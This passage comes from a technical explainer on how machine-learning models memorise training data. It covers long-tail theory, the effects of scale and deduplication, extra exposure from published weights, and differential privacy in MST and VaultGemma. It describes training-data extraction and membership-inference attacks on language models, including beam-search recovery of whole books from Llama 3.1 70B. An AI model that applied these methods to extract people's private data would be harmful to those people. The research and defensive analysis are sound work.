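where τ depends on how common the rare groups are. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups, with the i-th most common group having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, and τ is about 0.47/n. A learner that fits none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

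An X-ray's label, such as "sarcoidosis", takes much less information to store than the X-ray itself. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument from labels to whole examples, using simplified versions of next-word prediction and image labelling. In these problems, any learner close to the best accuracy must encode nearly everything about many one-off examples, including details irrelevant to the task, because one example of a group is not enough to show which details matter.

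Their theorem concerns information in the weights and does not show that an attacker could extract it. It also assumes that the groups are independent, which is a large simplification for language. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls it unclear whether such results apply to more typical datasets.

### How far the argument covers tables and text

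Feldman's argument fits the finding that TabDDPM exposes atypical people, but it does not show that a useful table must expose them. In the income test, Synthpop captured the general pattern about as well as TabDDPM, with no clear sign of memorisation. But the argument applies only where accuracy depends on rare groups, as it does for a hospital that wants synthetic records of an uncommon disease but not for one that wants average admission costs.

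Language models also memorise rare strings. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 20 million parameters on mostly English text after removing all duplicates. The model typically memorised the sequences with the rarest words the most. It could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from a single token.

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on files about invented job applicants. Each file included a number that followed from other facts in the file by an unstated rule. The models learned the rule and memorised almost nothing when it was easy, but when it was too hard to learn, they linked each number to the applicant's name and ID instead. Memorisation was also stronger when records with unpredictable answers were rare among easy ones.

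Feldman's argument covers rare records in both settings, but it does not explain why models memorise repeated text, such as a licence notice that appears on 1,000 web pages. Reproducing such text lowers the training loss whether or not it helps the model with new text.

### Four quantities behind "scale"

In claims that risk grows with "scale", the word may mean the number of parameters, distinct training records, copies of one record or passes over the data. Suppose a hospital trains a model with 1 billion parameters on a million distinct letters, including three copies of Brandt's, and makes two passes over the data, so the model is trained on her letter six times. A larger model, more letters from other patients, a fourth copy and a third pass would each change her risk differently.

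Experiments often change several of these factors at once. In the likelihood-ratio attacks by Hayes and colleagues, the larger models were also trained on more text, so the lack of a steady trend with size is weak evidence about the effect of parameter count alone.

### Repetition

*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) measured how often models with up to 1.5 billion parameters reproduced training passages without a prompt. The models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. Frequently repeated passages may also be formulaic, so their predictability could explain part of this difference.

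In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted texts into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, choosing the number of copies at random from 0 to 256. More copies led to more memorisation. When the training data contained 16 copies of an invented biography, an attacker who knew everything in it except one detail could almost always infer that detail from an 8-billion-parameter model. An attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse.

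Repetition can expose a record even when the wording of each copy differs. In an experiment by Wei and colleagues, an attacker who had only the name could extract more from the larger model when it was trained on differently worded copies of a biography than when it was trained on many exact copies. Software that removes identical passages would miss several differently worded documents that all mention Brandt's diagnosis.

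### What deduplication removes

Kandpal and colleagues also compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. In a million samples from each, the first produced 1,427,212 distinct 400-character stretches of training text and the second produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

Maricato found no such benefit from deduplication in the test of email addresses and telephone numbers. With the control for common identifiers, Pythia-2.8B leaked 12.8% of the identifiers, and a version trained on deduplicated data leaked 14.0%. Without the control, both models reproduced the same 77 of the 500 identifiers, the standard model alone reproduced another 9, and the deduplicated model alone reproduced another 13. The difference between 9 and 13 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52).

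Both results can hold, for several reasons:

- Pythia's developers removed whole documents that closely resembled others. An email address in the footer of 200 otherwise different web pages would survive.
- Kandpal and colleagues counted whatever the models produced unprompted, which favours heavily repeated passages. Maricato supplied the exact text before each identifier, which can draw out strings that a model would almost never produce unprompted.
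- Deduplication shrank the Pile from about 300 billion tokens to 207 billion, but both Pythia models trained on about 300 billion. The deduplicated model therefore went through its data about one and a half times, and the extra exposure may have offset the benefit.
- If few of the 500 documents had near-duplicates, there was little for deduplication to change.

Maricato warns that the test could have missed a reduction of a few percentage points. The paired counts narrow the range somewhat, giving a 95% interval from about 1 point fewer reproductions to 2.6 points more, so deduplication is unlikely to have a large net benefit for documents like these under Pythia's training schedule. It can still cut the total amount of training text a model reproduces, but it offers little assurance that the model won't reproduce one person's telephone number.

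### Parameters

The effect of model size is easier to isolate in the Pythia models, because they were all trained on the Pile and Maricato tested them on the same 500 documents.

| Parameters | Identifiers leaked |
|---|---|
| 410 million | 5.6% |
| 1 billion | 8.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 12.8% |
| 6.9 billion | 16.6% |

A model about 17 times as large leaked three times as many identifiers. The rate for prose also rose, from 4.0% to 12.1%, so the increase was not confined to code. The models produced about 6% of the identifiers after an unrelated prefix, regardless of size, so larger models were not simply producing common addresses more often.

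Larger models may also be better at working out an address from clues in the prompt, which Maricato's control does not rule out. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) separates memorisation from such inference for sequences that occur only once in the training data. Extraction and memorisation both increased with model size, but the share of extracted sequences that were memorised generally fell. Better guessing may therefore explain some of the growth in the table.

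*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) extends the trend to larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters. It reports that the memorisation rate rises roughly with the logarithm of model size but varies widely between model families, and that more capable models do not necessarily memorise more. Extrapolating the Pythia trend to 70 billion parameters would give a leak rate of about 26%, but the differences between families make that a poor forecast for any other developer's model.

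The amount of text an attacker can extract does not always rise in proportion to the amount a model has memorised. In matched comparisons on books, Cooper and colleagues could identify a passage as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B even when the model had only about a 10⁻²⁷ chance of producing it.

Size may also matter less in fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size among models with up to 1.4 billion parameters when they stopped training once the loss on unseen data was lowest.

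### Capacity per parameter

Morris and colleagues estimated how much a model can memorise by training small language models on random tokens. Nothing in random data is predictable, so any improvement in prediction must come from memorisation. For N sequences of S tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of V tokens, they computed

memorised bits = N × S × log₂ V − bits needed to encode the data using the model

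With 2,048 possible tokens, each token carries 11 bits, and a 64-token sequence carries 704. As the number of training sequences grew, the total a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences.

That figure depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar approach with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter.

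Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Assume, for illustration, that each token carries 3 bits that general knowledge of language cannot predict:

capacity = 8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits

corpus = 15 trillion × 3 = 45 trillion bits

Even if the model used its whole capacity to store training data, it could hold at most about one part in 1,600 of it. It therefore cannot have memorised most of the corpus, but it could still have memorised Brandt's letter. A 500-token letter would take about 1,500 bits, so the model has room for 19 million such letters, or about 4 million at 0.8 bits per parameter. If the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter also held for image generators, Stable Diffusion would have about 20 bits for each training image, which is far too little to store a photograph. Researchers still extracted 109 of its training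 images.

Morris and colleagues also predict that membership inference will fail on the average text when a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. Their prediction covers only attacks that use the loss alone. In the OLMo experiment, a good reference model made membership inference much more effective.

Small tables, by contrast, can fit entirely within a generator's capacity. Suppose a neural generator with a million parameters learns from 1,000 patients, and each row carries 50 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the generator could store the whole table 72 times over. Limited capacity may restrict how many people a large language model exposes, but it would not protect anyone in this table.

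### Training-set size

Training on more records can make a release safer or riskier, depending on how the data holder produces the release. Golob and colleagues enlarged a table of diabetes data from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention a hundredfold and attacked each release with a random forest. An attacker who always guessed the most common value would score 42.5.

| Release | Reconstruction score, 1,000 rows | Reconstruction score, 100,000 rows |
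|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 75.1 | 47.7 |
| Cell suppression | 58.6 | 87.1 |

As the table grew, the attacker's advantage over a simple guess fell from 32.6 points to 5.2 with TabDDPM, because each person had less influence on the generator. With cell suppression, the advantage rose from 16.1 points to 44.6, because more people shared their quasi-identifiers with enough others for their rows to stay in the release.

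Language models behave like TabDDPM in this respect. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and on nearly all tasks additional copies increased memorisation less in the larger set. They recommend diluting sensitive data by enlarging the training set. That works only if the added data does not contain more copies, and a developer who collects five times as many web pages may also collect more pages about Brandt.

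### Passes and timing

An extra pass over the data repeats every record, so its effect differs from that of an extra copy of one record. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled how often a model reproduced training passages, regardless of how many copies of each passage the data contained. They also found that passages with ten copies were reproduced a thousand times as often as passages with one. If reproduction follows a power law, doubling the copies would multiply it by about eight.

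Memorisation also depends on when in training the model sees a text. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. When they inserted them only in the last quarter, it memorised more than when they spread the texts throughout training. They attribute the difference to forgetting, but late text may also be easier to learn. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), models needed fewer presentations to memorise a sequence as training went on. After a switch to new data, a model with 57 million parameters learned some sequences from a single presentation.

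In fine-tuning, a hospital can limit the number of passes by stopping when the loss on unseen letters is lowest. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that memorisation kept rising until about ten times as many passes, so stopping early avoids much of it. But the loss is an average over all tokens, and stopping early helped least with rare, unpredictable details in otherwise predictable text, such as Brandt's telephone number in a standard discharge letter.

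## What changes when model weights are published

Suppose a hospital has trained a generator on its patients' records. It could publish 1,000 synthetic rows and keep the generator private, or publish the generator's weights and let researchers generate as many rows as they like. Publishing the weights exposes patients at least as much as publishing the rows, whatever kind of generator the hospital used.

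### Every attack on the table also works with the weights

Let D be the real records, θ the weights and S the synthetic table. The software makes S from θ and some random numbers Z, without looking at D again:

D → θ → S, where S = G(θ, Z)

Anyone who has θ can draw fresh random numbers, make a table of the same kind as S and run any table attack on it. Therefore

best possible success with θ ≥ best possible success with S

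Processing the weights can lose information about the patients but cannot add any (the data-processing inequality). A differential privacy guarantee for a model covers its outputs for the same reason.

Some attacks on published generators start by generating a large synthetic dataset. *MACE* (2020) describes one that then measures how closely the dataset's rows surround the candidate record. The attack that Stadler and colleagues ran on synthetic tables needs only the generator's output, so someone with the weights could run it on a million rows instead of 1,000.

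The argument fails if the hospital uses the real records again after fitting the generator. For example, if it deletes every synthetic row that is too close to a real patient's, the gaps in the table may reveal something about the real records that the weights do not.

The argument also compares only two releases of the same fitted model, so it does not show that a large language model's weights expose Ilse Brandt more than a synthetic table from TabDDPM does. The language model may have been trained on her letter once, among billions of documents, while TabDDPM may have been trained on her row thousands of times. A successful attack on TabDDPM's table sets a minimum for what an attacker can learn from TabDDPM's weights, but not from Llama's.

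### How much more an attacker learns

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, compared attacks that use a language model's token probabilities with attacks that use only synthetic text from the model. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on film reviews or news articles, and planted test passages in the data, each repeated 12 times. An attacker who could see the token probabilities distinguished planted passages from ones left out with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.999. An attacker who had only the synthetic text reached 0.62 to 0.74 with the best of three methods. A passage had to occur 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the probabilities.

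The two attacks also worked best on different passages. Passages with very unusual wording were easier to detect from the probabilities but harder to detect from the synthetic text. The model had memorised them, but it rarely wrote anything like them when asked for an ordinary review. A hospital that tests only its synthetic letters could therefore overlook the patients who would be most exposed if it published the weights.

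*What do you want from theory alone?* (Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2024) reports attacks on MST, a generator of synthetic tables, with a guaranteed epsilon of 4. The researchers fitted MST thousands of times to tiny datasets designed to make leaks easy to detect, then calculated the smallest epsilon that could explain each attack's success. This was 0.00 when the attack used only the synthetic tables and 3.10 when it used the noisy counts inside the fitted generator. The attack on the tables found no leak, but a better attack might.

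An attacker with unlimited synthetic rows might seem able to work out the weights and close the gap. Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release*, prove that this need not happen. Their generator multiplies random numbers by a matrix of noisy parameters, V. Endless rows reveal the product VᵀV, but many different matrices give the same product, so V itself stays partly hidden. The leak from the rows is then at most roughly this fraction of the leak from the parameters:

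C² / (d/k + C²)

Here k is the number of columns, d is the width of the generator, and C is a limit on the size of the parameters before noise is added, relative to the noise. With d = 1,000, k = 10 and C = 5, the fraction is one fifth. The benefit disappears if the parameters can be arbitrarily large, and the proof covers only linear generators.

It is less clear how much the weights add for an attacker who already has exact probabilities. *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) argued that the best membership attack needs only the model's loss on the record, and *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* still calls attacks without the weights nearly as effective as attacks with them. But *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) shows that the 2019 claim fails for stochastic gradient descent, the standard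 way to train neural networks, and that an optimal attack needs the weights. It leaves open how much more such an attack would find in a large language model.

### Computing a probability instead of sampling

The weights also give an attacker more freedom than either a table or a provider's service:

| | Synthetic table | Service run by a provider | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability of a suspected passage | No | Sometimes | Yes |
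| Number of outputs | Fixed | Up to the provider's limit | Unlimited |
| Filter on outputs | Only before publication | If the provider runs one | None the attacker cannot remove |
| Further training | No | If the provider offers it | Yes |
| Publisher can withdraw it | No | Yes | No |

If a model has memorised Brandt's letter, further training on unrelated text can make the letter easier to extract, for example by undoing the training that made a chatbot refuse to reproduce it. Training on unrelated text cannot add the letter to a model that holds nothing about it.

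To see what exact probabilities are worth, suppose that a model, given the opening of Brandt's letter, has a probability of 0.001 of writing the next 50 tokens exactly. The number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of producing them at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 2,995

Suppose a model has a 0.001 probability of reproducing a letter from its training data each time it is given a certain prompt. Someone who can only sample its outputs would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the letter at least once. For any small probability p, the number of attempts needed is about 3/p. Someone who has the weights and a copy of the letter can instead compute the probability directly, in a single pass of the model.

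That helps only someone who already has the letter, such as an auditor. Sampling can reveal the text to someone who has never seen it, but the correct version will be among nearly 3,000 wrong ones.

Exact probabilities can still help an attacker who does not have the letter, if there are few possibilities to check. The attacker could insert each of 500 diseases into a sentence about Brandt and compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. This comparison is possible even if all 500 versions are too improbable to sample, as they might be if the model would normally refuse to answer. As with a synthetic table, the top-ranked disease may reflect general medical knowledge rather than her letter.

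An attacker with the weights can also choose how the model generates text. Cooper and colleagues estimated near-verbatim extraction with a beam search, which takes about as much computation as 20 samples and can find passages that random sampling would probably miss. On *The Da Vinci Code*, using Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B, the top result for each prompt recovered 6.1% of the book verbatim and 13.6% near-verbatim. The full set of 800 results per prompt included near-verbatim passages, covering 2.3% of the book, that would each have taken more than 100,000 random samples to find. The figure of 2,995 attempts therefore applies only to random sampling, and an attacker with the weights may need much less computation.

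### Memorised passages that nobody could sample

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* uses exact probabilities to test how much of four books Llama 3.1 70B has memorised. The conformal test does not apply to a single book, which is not a sample from a population, so Cooper and colleagues paired each book with one that the same author published after the model's training cutoff. They computed the probability of every overlapping 50-token passage in both books, given the 50 tokens before it. They removed passages in the newer book that quoted older texts, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in the newer *Hunger Games* novel. They used the highest remaining probability in the newer book, rounded up to a power of ten, as the threshold for the older book.

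| Book in the training data | Threshold | Share of book above it | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | None reported |

These thresholds have no guaranteed false-positive rate, and each depends on a single comparison book. But *Killer Instinct* was also in the training data, and only one of its passages exceeded the threshold, so being older is not enough for a book to exceed it. A poor match between two books could not easily explain results for half a book that are 100,000 times above the threshold.

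Sampling would not recover most of this memorised text in practice. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹ of being generated, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of extracting it. With 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could expect to extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% allowing for small differences.

There can be strong evidence that a model has memorised a 50-token passage even if the model will almost never output it, because the passage's probability is the product of 50 token probabilities. A passage probability of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to an average of about 38% per token. Suppose, for illustration, that the model averages 20% per token on similar text that was not in its training data, which gives a passage probability of about 10⁻³⁵. The memorised passage is then about 10¹⁴ times as probable as the other one, which is overwhelming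 evidence of memorisation. But to reproduce the passage, the model has to generate the right token 50 times in a row, and at about 38% each time it will practically never do so.

A model that is unlikely to reproduce a whole letter may still reveal facts from it. If Brandt's diagnosis takes up three tokens and each has a probability of 38% after the correct opening, the model will produce the diagnosis about once in every 18 attempts. The true rate could be much lower, because names and diagnoses are often harder to predict than the words around them. Because the model may have guessed a short passage like this, producing it can disclose a secret without proving memorisation. A long passage can prove memorisation even if there is no practical way to extract it.

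### Whole books from open models

Some passages are both memorised and easy to extract. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and counted a 50-token passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it from the preceding 50 tokens. In books published after the training data ends, they found only copyright notices and popular quotations.

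Most models had memorised hardly anything of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. Passages it could reproduce covered about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* book, and passages it would produce at least half the time covered 43%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta, coverage was below 0.4% on every model. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection that contains these books. That average obscures its memorisation of nearly all of *Harry Potter*, just as an average AUC can obscure a few highly exposed patients.

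Developers' choices also affect how much text a model can reproduce. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce passages covering 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9% and 5.8% for similarly sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Longer prompts also increased coverage. For Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80% with 800.

The team then gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search to generate the rest of *Harry Potter*, producing a near-exact copy of the 304-page book. The model tended to stop at the end of each chapter, so their program replaced the stop signal with the next chapter heading. The team could easily run the beam search and make this fix because they controlled the weights.

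Like famous datasets, popular books are a poor guide to private records, because parts of them appear on many websites.

### Whether closed access lowers the risk

Closed commercial models have also reproduced long passages. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained nearly all of some books, though most of their experiments yielded 10% of a book or less.

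Closed access still lowers the risk. A provider can limit the number of requests, block outputs that match known training text and withhold token probabilities, which would rule out the stronger of the two attacks in *The Canary's Echo*. But hiding the weights guarantees little by itself. *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear regression that if an attacker chooses the model's input, a single output can leak as much as the whole model in the worst case. A small number of outputs from random, hidden inputs leaks less. The worst case requires contrived data, and a chatbot user does not control the randomness in the model's replies, so real services may leak far less.

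Closed access also makes the remaining risk harder to measure. If a tester sends a prompt 1,000 times and never sees the training passage, the passage could still have a probability of up to about 0.3% of appearing in each response. If that probability were 0.1%, the tester would have a 37% chance of never seeing the passage, but about 1,000 of a million users who sent the same prompt would receive it. Many people might type the standard opening of a hospital form, though few would ever type the opening of Brandt's letter.

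The same conflict between secrecy and testing arises with synthetic tables. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) advises data holders to disclose as little as possible about their generator, but outside researchers need those details to find some faults. Annamalai and colleagues list seven privacy violations in software for differentially private synthetic data. They found five from the synthetic tables alone, but needed access to the fitted model or its training to find the other two. One of those two was in a program that experts had already checked for a NIST competition.

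A provider can avoid much of this conflict by keeping the weights private but letting independent auditors compute exact probabilities. Without such an audit, a low extraction rate from a closed model is weak evidence that the model has memorised little.

### Releases that nobody can withdraw

If someone finds Brandt's letter in a closed model, the provider can block it, retrain the model without it or shut the service down. With open weights, none of these steps affects the copies that other people hold. Cooper and colleagues report that users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, 105,029 times in May 2025. They estimate a million downloads since its release, which they consider conservative. They also note that a court could order the destruction of copies that infringe copyright, but it would struggle to find a million of them, let alone every model fine-tuned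 from them.

Arguably, copyright law has no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones, but it should not protect every open model either, because developers' choices affect how much a model memorises. Privacy is a stronger reason to treat them differently, because damages can compensate an author for lost sales but cannot make a leaked diagnosis secret again.

A hospital cannot recall a published synthetic table any more than it can recall published weights, and new attacks on both may appear after release. Meta released the first Llama models in 2023, and the beam search that revealed additional near-verbatim text in one of them dates from 2026. Attackers who have a model's weights can query them in ways that nobody had thought of at the time of release. If a hospital publishes only a table and deletes the generator, later attackers cannot learn more about its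 patients from the release than the rows contain.

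## Differential privacy for tables and for large models

A differential privacy guarantee limits even attacks that nobody has invented yet, because it covers anything anyone could do with the release. The same definition applies to synthetic tables and language models, but developers satisfy it in different ways. The guarantee often protects a whole person in a table but only a stretch of text in a language model.

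### Adding noise to counts

In the hospital's table, the number of patients in their sixties with sarcoidosis is 3 with Ilse Brandt's record and 2 without it. Suppose the hospital adds bell-shaped random noise with a standard deviation of 10 and publishes the result, 9. That result is only about 1.07 times as likely with her record as without it. Her record also adds one to a count in every other set of counts the hospital publishes, so the evidence about her accumulates, and the hospital must add more noise to each set if it publishes more of them. The small term δ allows for the very rare cases in which the noise is so large that the factor exceeds e^ε.

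MST makes a whole table out of such counts. McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon (2021), in *Winning the NIST Contest*, describe how it works:

1. MST counts how often each value occurs in each column and adds noise. If a value's noisy count is less than three times the standard deviation of the noise, MST merges it into an "other" category.
2. It chooses pairs of columns to count together, favouring pairs whose real counts differ most from what unrelated columns would produce. The choice depends on the real records, so it has to be partly random. MST stops when the pairs link all the columns.
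3. It counts every combination of values in each chosen pair and adds noise.
4. It finds a distribution over complete rows that fits the noisy counts as closely as possible, and generates synthetic rows from it.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, a diagnosis shared by fewer than about 30 patients would usually be grouped under "other". This protects Brandt but makes the table useless for studying sarcoidosis.

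McKenna and colleagues illustrate the fitting step with 1,000 people from the 1940 US census. They counted sex against labour-force status, and labour-force status against school attendance, with a noise level of 50. At the δ used in the contest, this corresponds to an epsilon of about 0.2, which is very strict. Four of the counts were:

| Group | True count | With noise | After fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
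| Men in the labour force | 316 | 244.4 | 254.6 |
| Men outside it | 65 | 124.5 | 121.7 |
| Women in the labour force | 23 | −21.4 | 0 |
| Women outside it | 282 | 318.0 | 315.2 |

Fitting removed the negative count and made the two sets of counts agree on the number of people outside the labour force. It also reduced the total error, but only from 251 to 213 in the set shown here. Sex and school attendance were not one of the chosen pairs, so the fitted model linked them only through labour-force status. Its estimate was 219 women and girls at school, when the true number was 103.

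### Adding noise to training

For a neural network, developers add the noise during training. Ordinary training computes gradients, which are lists of small changes to the weights that would make the training text more probable. The private version, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), works as follows:

1. The software draws a batch of sequences at random, giving each sequence the same small chance of inclusion.
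2. It computes a separate gradient for each sequence in the batch.
3. It clips the gradients, which means shortening any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C.
4. It adds the clipped gradients together and adds random noise with a standard deviation of z × C to every entry.
5. It divides the result by the expected batch size, updates the weights and draws the next batch.

Clipping is necessary because a gradient has no natural size limit, whereas one person can change a count by at most 1. Without clipping, an unusual letter might change the weights far more than the noise could hide.

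Google used DP-SGD to train VaultGemma, an open-weight language model with 1 billion parameters. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch, and z was 0.614. One sequence could therefore shift the sum by 1.6 times the standard deviation of the noise in the direction of the shift. That would be weak protection against an attacker who knew which batch contained the sequence, so much of the protection comes from choosing batches at random. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, so each sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any one batch. The resulting guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence.

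Large batches help because they spread the same noise over more text. *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), recommends training a much smaller model with much larger batches than one would use without differential privacy. A hospital with 20,000 letters can't make its batches very large, so noise will reduce its model's accuracy more.

δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published each record outright with probability δ would satisfy the definition. The product of δ and the number of records was less than one millionth in the NIST contest, but is about 1.4 for VaultGemma. VaultGemma's formal guarantee is therefore weaker in this respect, but the figure is not evidence of a leak, since DP-SGD does not publish sequences outright.

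### What happens after the noise

Once a release satisfies differential privacy, no further processing can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the real records again. This is the post-processing property. Let g be any procedure that someone applies to the release, and let S be any set of its possible results. The releases that g turns into a result in S are themselves a set of possible releases, so the definition already covers them:

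Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

MST's fourth step uses only the noisy counts, so the hospital can generate as many synthetic rows as it likes without weakening the privacy guarantee. VaultGemma's guarantee likewise holds even if an attacker downloads the weights and computes exact probabilities, runs a beam search or trains the model further on unrelated text. This makes differential privacy especially useful for open weights, because the publisher cannot control what attackers do with them.

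The differential privacy guarantee doesn't cover information that leaks in other ways, such as through the privacy scores that ReconSyn exploited or the column ranges that some generators took from the real data. VaultGemma has a similar gap, though probably a small one. Google built its tokenizer without differential privacy, so the guarantee doesn't cover anything the list of tokens might reveal.

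### The limit on membership inference

With δ included, the limit on any membership attack is

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 2, no attack with a false-positive rate of 1% can identify more than about 7.4% of members. This bound carries over fully from tables to language models because it holds whether a record is a table row or a sequence of text, and however large the model is. However, the assumption that one record contains everything about one person often doesn't hold for language models.

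Suppose Brandt appears in k sequences. Removing them one at a time and applying the definition at each step gives

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(D without her) ∈ S] + δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

Under group privacy, a person whose data appears in k sequences has an epsilon of kε, so the factor e^(kε) grows exponentially with k. The table shows the resulting guarantees at VaultGemma's ε and δ. The last column gives an upper bound on the probability that an attacker correctly guesses, in one attempt, a ten-digit telephone number that appears in all k sequences and can't be learned from any other source.

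| Sequences about Brandt | Her epsilon | Most members caught at 1% false positives | Highest chance of guessing the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4% | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 2 | 4 | 54.6% | 1 in 157 million |
| 5 | 10 | No useful limit | 1 in 390,000 |
| 7 | 14 | No useful limit | 1 in 7,100 |
| 12 | 24 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

With five sequences, the guarantee no longer usefully limits membership inference at this false-positive rate, but it still largely rules out extraction of the telephone number. The number is so hard to guess that even a 22,000-fold increase leaves the chance tiny. A diagnosis is easier to guess, so the guarantee protects it less. If an attacker could guess "sarcoidosis" correctly 10% of the time without Brandt's data, a guarantee of ε = 2 allows a success rate of up to 74% with a single sequence. These figures are upper limits, and real attacks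 may succeed far less often. An analysis tailored to DP-SGD might also give tighter limits for groups of sequences than this general formula.

### A sequence is not a person

If a hospital table has several rows per patient, the hospital can usually group them by patient number and add enough noise to protect the whole group. Web text has no equivalent identifier, and record boundaries are unclear even for a single document.

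VaultGemma's sequences correspond only loosely to documents, because its training pipeline packs several short documents into one sequence and splits long documents across several. Some sources also contribute the same document up to seven times, though most contribute it fewer than three times. The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. Brandt's letter could therefore have an epsilon of 14, even if it appeared on only one web page and fit in one sequence. Copies on other websites and other documents that mention her diagnosis would raise the epsilon further.

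Sinha and McKenna acknowledge this, explaining that if a fact appears in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but that it can generally provide facts that appear in many. The first claim is slightly too strong, since ε = 2 allows one sequence to make some answers seven times as likely. They also say that protecting each user would be better where data map clearly to users.

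A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters is in that position. It could treat all of a patient's letters as one unit and clip their combined gradient, which would give a guarantee for each patient. This would need more noise for the same epsilon, and if a letter about Brandt mentioned her sister's illness, the sister would still not be protected as a patient in her own right.

### What VaultGemma gained and lost

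The developers ran the prefix test on about a million passages from VaultGemma's training data, using 50-token prefixes and suffixes. They also counted near matches, with an edit distance of up to 10%. They detected no memorisation, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. This result usefully supplements the guarantee, which is weak for text repeated in many sequences, because the sample presumably included such text.

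A result of zero in a million is compatible with a rate of up to about three in a million for passages like those in the sample. The test also counts only text that the model outputs, so it would have missed most of the book passages that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised.

The cost in capability was large:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
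| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |

*VaultGemma* reports that the model is about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. The largest relative loss in the table is on trivia, which makes sense because DP-SGD suppresses facts that appear in few sequences, whether or not they are private. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, which also had newer training data and methods.

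No language model larger than VaultGemma seems to have been pretrained with differential privacy since. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software library that Google used, mentions private fine-tuning of models with several billion parameters, but its pretraining example is still VaultGemma. In the June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha also moved on to fine-tuning, with the narrower aim of protecting the fine-tuning data from extraction.

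### Raising epsilon on tables

A data holder who finds the noise too damaging can raise epsilon. Golob and colleagues measured how this affects reconstruction from tables made by six differentially private generators. On the Adult dataset, raising epsilon from 0.1 to 10 increased the average score of three attacks by 5.7 to 11.4 points, depending on the generator. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed the score by between −0.9 and +3.4 points.

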